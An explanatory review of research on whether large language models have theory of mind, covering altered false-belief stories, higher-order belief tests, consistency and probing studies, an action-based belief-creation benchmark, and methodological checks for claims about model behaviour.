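In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, James Strachan and colleagues tested both people and models on Ullman's four altered versions of the cat story. They also wrote two more stories with the same structure, about orange juice and biscuits, and included the unaltered versions. Each of the 757 participants answered one question about one story, and 605 of them got an altered version.

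GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the containers were transparent, when the object was on top of the containers rather than inside them, and when the character had heard about the move in advance. People also failed in the first two cases, where they tended to say that John would look where he had left the cat, even though he could have seen it elsewhere as soon as he came in.

Strachan and colleagues point out that in both of these versions the character can learn the truth only after returning to the room. Some participants may have taken the question to be about where John would go first. Whatever the reason, these two changes are poor evidence that a model lacks an ability that people have. The advance warning is much better evidence, because people did well on it and the GPT models did not. The experiment left out all four changes to the popcorn bag, including the label that Sam writes herself.

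According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024), one referee thought that the models did much worse than people on the altered stories, and asked whether models and people made the same kinds of mistakes. The referee noted that people also make mistakes in multiplication, but that this does not show that a machine that fails on new problems has learned to multiply. This is a good reason to study the errors more closely, but it does not show that Ullman was right to assume people would find all the changes trivial.

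The referee had also tried a new story on GPT-4. Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and goes to the bathroom. Beth thinks about taking them out, but doesn't do so until Anna is back, when she moves them to the front pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The referee suspected that psychologists who had read many Sally and Anne stories might make the same mistake if they were skimming.

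Natalie Shapira and colleagues had tested models more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). Strachan and colleagues cite that study for the finding that small alterations make models fail, and for the suspicion that models rely on shallow shortcuts. Kosinski cites it among studies that found abilities resembling theory of mind. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can pass tests with many ordinary stories and still fail on altered versions.

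In a July 2025 letter to PNAS, Pang and colleagues suggested that developers had probably trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, given how suddenly the scores rose. They proposed testing models with a transparent container, where still attributing a false belief would indicate explicit training. Ullman had already tried this on GPT-3.5, and Strachan and colleagues on GPT-4. People also failed the transparent-container version, so a model's failure alone doesn't show how it was trained.

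Their other proposals look more useful. One is to write tasks with an entirely new pattern, instead of changing the names and objects. Another is to train an older model on such tasks and see whether its scores rise sharply. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

### Wider tests of theory of mind

False-belief stories cover only a small part of theory of mind. In the main part of their study, Strachan and colleagues also tested hints, irony, faux pas and stories involving things like lies and misunderstandings. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on every test except faux pas.

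GPT-4's errors there came mostly from not giving a definite answer. In one story, Lisa calls some curtains horrible just after her friend Jill has bought and hung them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 replied that the story did not make this clear. Of 349 answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to questions of this kind, only two said that the speaker did know. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every story right, so its low score on the original question underestimated what it could infer.

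Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested beliefs about beliefs. "I think that you believe that she knows" involves three mental states, so it is a third-order statement. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words and asked whether statements of the second to sixth order were true or false. They also included factual statements of similar length to check that respondents could follow the story and the grammar.

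The models date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 did not differ significantly from people overall, and it scored higher than they did on sixth-order statements. Google's Flan-PaLM scored nearly as well as GPT-4. An older Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and scored exactly 50%, because half the statements were true.

The researchers collected 29,259 responses and used the majority answer to each statement as the human benchmark. This benchmark was demanding because a majority answer is usually more accurate than one person's. However, GPT-4's lead at the sixth order comes from only 14 statements, two for each story.

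## What passing or failing a test shows about the model

Kosinski presented his 2023 results as a dilemma. In Ullman's paraphrase, we must either accept that the standard tests measure theory of mind, and therefore that a model that passes them has it, or re-examine the tests and perhaps give them up. Kosinski took the first option.

Ullman used his altered stories to argue that GPT-3.5 did not really pass. But he thought later models might pass both the classic and altered stories, so he also argued that the dilemma itself is mistaken.

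### Can a test work for children and not for machines?

Ullman argues that how we interpret a behavior should depend on what we know about its source. It is rude to ignore a person who tells you to have a nice day, but not to ignore a recording that plays the same words whenever a sensor detects someone. Children have had far less language input than a model and probably work differently, so a model may have learned shortcuts that a four-year-old could not have.

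Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make the same point with the mirror test. A child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and passes by touching its own forehead instead of the reflection. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, without recognising itself, but the test may still work well for children.

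Hu and colleagues distinguish behaviour-matching, giving the same answers as people, from computation-matching, reaching those answers by the same kind of process. In Ullman's analogy, a machine that has only memorised its multiplications matches behaviour but not computation. Hu and colleagues think this distinction explains much of the disagreement about theory of mind. Studies that report success mostly compare answers, while studies that report failure mostly look for signs of a different process, so both can be right.

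This defeats the dilemma, but it does not show that any particular model lacks theory of mind. We know how the robot works because the engineer wrote its only rule. Nobody wrote such a rule for GPT-4, so a sceptic has to suggest a shortcut that would produce the model's answers and then test for it. Otherwise, the sceptic could dismiss any result by saying it might come from a shortcut.

Computation-matching also has a target that nobody can fully specify, because psychologists still disagree about whether people apply a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states more directly from what they observe.

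### Does the difference matter in practice?

Kosinski replied in 2024 that a machine that behaves as if it has theory of mind is as important in practice as one that has it. He quoted Alan Turing's remark that we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about whether other people do.

He also responds to John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written instructions, and concluded that a computer running a program does not understand language either. Kosinski imagines replacing each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator does exactly what the neuron did. He thinks this replica would understand Chinese, although none of the operators would. If so, theory of mind must appear somewhere between a single room and the full replica. He leaves readers to decide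 whether language models have reached that point.

The thought experiment is a reasonable argument that a machine could have theory of mind, which Ullman already accepts, but it doesn't show which machines have it.

The practical argument works for a perfect imitation, but no test shows that an imitation is perfect. A system that always expects people to be wrong gets every ordinary Sally and Anne story right, but fails when the story has Anne phone Sally to say she has moved the chocolate. So even someone who cares only about behaviour needs to know enough about the process to predict what the model will do outside the test.

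### Finding the step that fails

When a model fails an altered story, researchers can add one piece of information at a time and see which addition corrects the answer. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 stories about transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to answer whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

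They ran each version of each story 20 times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
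| She reads, looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads, looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She reads, looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Guessing between the two foods would give 50%, so the models did worse than chance on the basic version. Kosinski suggested that a model might fail such stories because it does not understand transparency. Explaining the word made no difference here, so this probably wasn't the main problem.

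The last two rows are controls for whether GPT-4 improved just because the story had an extra sentence after the label, or because it mentioned something going on in Anna's mind. Both additions helped, but much less than saying that she recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

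GPT-4 could use Anna's knowledge once the story stated it, which narrows its failure to working out what she knew from what she could see. That step is a central part of theory of mind, so this is still a failure of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues similarly think that GPT-4 was doing more than superficial pattern matching, but that its theory of mind was less robust than a person's.

### Retesting newer models

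de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave newer models fresh stories based on seven of Ullman's eight changes. Each story had two questions. A correct answer with a sound explanation earned one point, and a partly correct response earned half a point.

| Model | Five of the changes (out of 10) | Object moved between transparent containers (out of 2) | Object moved from the top of one container to another (out of 2) |
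|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

This is a large improvement on GPT-3.5's results with Ullman's stories. But each change was tested with only one story, so the differences between the models mean little. GPT-5's lower score in the first column comes mostly from one question about a driver who cannot read a road sign.

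In the story that every model failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. According to the scoring, Adu should look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed this story and the one about transparent containers because both require picturing the scene.

A simpler explanation is that the expected answers are debatable. Both stories end with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and neither describes him looking around. In Ullman's version of the chest story, the character does look around the room. Strachan and colleagues had also found that people tend to fail the versions with these two changes. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of a difference between models and people.

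Claude's reasoning about the chest story is more revealing. It called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. A psychology student might recognise the test too, so recognising it is a fault only if the model then overlooks the details. However, written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, which are better evidence that models sometimes expect a false belief where there is none. The test uses reworded stories like Sally and Anne's, with both false and true beliefs. OpenAI's o3-mini has a setting for how much it reasons. From the lowest setting to the highest, its score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs and fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true beliefs. Its average was 64% at both settings, so the overall score would not have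 shown the change.

We would expect this from a model that increasingly assumes the character is wrong. Not all reasoning models show this pattern, though. When OpenAI's o1 reasoned more, its score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49%, although it still did far better on false ones.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether the answers of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o are consistent with each other, even if its theory of mind is unlike ours. This test doesn't require knowing how people reason.

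In the first study, Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o received all 243 combinations of the actual contents, what Jason believes each container holds, and which fruit he likes, and for each one predicted which container he would open.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with a simple model of human reasoning, in which Jason weighs what he expects to get against how far he has to walk. They also tested versions of the model that ignored his beliefs, his desires or the distance. The full model fitted GPT-4o's predictions best.

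This was an easy test. Crossing the room only makes sense if Jason thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes, which is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. So always answering "box" would match the human-like model about 85% of the time. But GPT-4o did something more complicated, because the full model fitted its answers better than this rule did.

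The second study replaced the containers with film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and replaced apples and oranges with action and romance films. Every situation in one world therefore had a counterpart in the other. The full model again fitted best, but less well than before. The next table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's answers in one world and its answers to the equivalent questions in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

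| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |
| Both beliefs and likes | 0.39 |

The match is poor except for beliefs, but the two worlds may be less equivalent than they look. Walking 50 steps for a fruit you like is obviously worthwhile, while waiting an hour and a half for a film may not be. Muchovej and colleagues do not report how consistent people are on the same questions, so it is hard to know how far below 1 a competent reasoner would fall.

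The third study avoids this problem by checking whether the model's answers about a single world are consistent with each other. For example, Jason dislikes oranges and walks to the basket. Suppose GPT-4o gives this action a probability of 90% if he believes the box holds only oranges, and 10% if he believes it holds only apples. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, seeing him walk to the basket should make the belief in oranges 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% likely. A model with a single account of how beliefs lead to actions should give roughly that probability when asked what Jason believes.

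GPT-4o's direct answers did not match the ones calculated from its own predictions. The researchers also ran a more lenient check, giving each inferred belief or desire back to GPT-4o to see whether it would predict the original action. It did not score perfectly on this check in either world. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. An imperfect score on the lenient check does not support so strong a conclusion, but the mismatch is still a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o used one coherent theory of mind.

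### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a story. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict something about the story from those numbers, such as where John thinks the cat is.

If every story has two locations and John is always wrong about which one the cat is in, a probe that detects only the cat's real location can still predict his belief every time. Researchers also need true-belief stories, so that his belief and the cat's location vary independently.

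Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, who found information about true and false beliefs in the internal representations of language models. The study used stories from research that recorded single neurons in people. The finding is suggestive, but a model can contain information that it doesn't use when it answers.

Steering can test whether the model relies on the information that a probe finds in its activations. The researcher shifts the activations in the direction that the probe associates with "John thinks the cat is in the box", then asks again where John will look and where the cat really is. If the model relies on that information, its answer to the first question should change to the box, and its answer to the second should stay the same. If both answers change, the researcher has probably altered how the model represents the facts instead of what it attributes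 to John.

Hu and colleagues warn that examining a model's internal activations does not settle what theory of mind is. Researchers still have to decide what would count as representing a belief, and different decisions can lead to different conclusions from the same activations.

### More models, and models that act

Most of the studies above tested a few models that only their developers can inspect. Developers can also train these models on the test items that users send them, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" a test.

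Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Anyone can download these models, and the downloaded copies do not change. The test used 12 stories about a moved object, each in 16 versions, from a 2023 study by Trott and others. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence mentioned a belief or an action, and the order in which the two locations appeared.

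In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities of the two locations depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the people in the 2023 study. The average across models was 56.4%, not far above chance. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model in the main sample had only 32 billion parameters, so these scores are little evidence of how the most capable models would do.

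Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence said John *thinks* the book is somewhere than when it said he *looks* for it there. The effect in people was within the range found in the models. Even a sensible choice of wording can therefore bias the answer.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can create beliefs, not just answer questions about them. The model receives a goal, such as making Liam believe that an object is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. It must do this by moving people and objects between rooms, not by persuading anyone in conversation. One solution is to let Liam see the object in the kitchen, send him out and then move it to the lobby, which gives the model Anne's role in the Sally-Anne test.

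Six models attempted 120 goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding. Forty people attempted the same 600 tasks between them. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to outperform the people, but its success rate varied more across settings than theirs did. The comparison is not exact, because the people used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two screening tasks.

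Models that answered questions about a situation well did not always act well in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of succeeding at a false-belief task were about one eighth of its odds of correctly answering questions about the same situation. If it answered 80% of the questions correctly, for example, it would succeed at about 33% of the tasks. GPT-5 did about equally well on both. Its success is hard to attribute to memorised Sally and Anne stories, but a model could do these tasks by tracking who has seen what, without understanding much else about people.

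### What a claim about a model's behaviour needs

The same problems arise when researchers report that a model has a preference, a bias or a personality trait. Suppose a model chooses to write a poem rather than code in 80 of 100 trials. If the poem was always the first option, the model may favour first options, so the researchers need to swap the order and the labels. They also need pairs in which the poem is the longer or harder task, in case the model is choosing whatever takes less work.

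Personality questionnaires need an equivalent of the true-belief control. A model that agrees it is talkative should disagree that it is quiet. If it agrees with both, its score reflects a tendency to agree.

Next, the researchers should reword the question and change the situation. GPT-3 became averse to risk when Binz and Schulz replaced slot machines with investment funds, so a result from one cover story supports a claim only about that story.

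Consistency checks need a comparison with chance. A model that prefers poems to code and code to essays should also prefer poems to essays. But a model that chose at random would pass this check three times out of four, because only two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. Ten options form 120 sets of three, and random choices would make about 30 of them circular, so finding only one or two would be real evidence of a stable ranking. The ranking could still reflect something superficial, like the length of each description, so a consistency check cannot replace repeating the test with reworded descriptions.

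It also helps to see what the model does when its choice has consequences. If it says it prefers poetry tasks but picks coding tasks whenever it can choose, its stated preference is a poor guide to its behaviour.

How many of these checks are necessary depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether its customer-service model recommends cautious investments can test a fixed version on a representative sample of customers' questions, and doesn't need to know much about how the model reaches its answers. A researcher who says that the model is cautious is predicting how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested, and needs evidence from several kinds of decisions, with different wordings and stakes.

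Negative results need the same care. If a model shows no preference or fails to recognise a belief, researchers should check that it understood the question, give people the same items and, as Pi and colleagues did, try supplying one missing step at a time.
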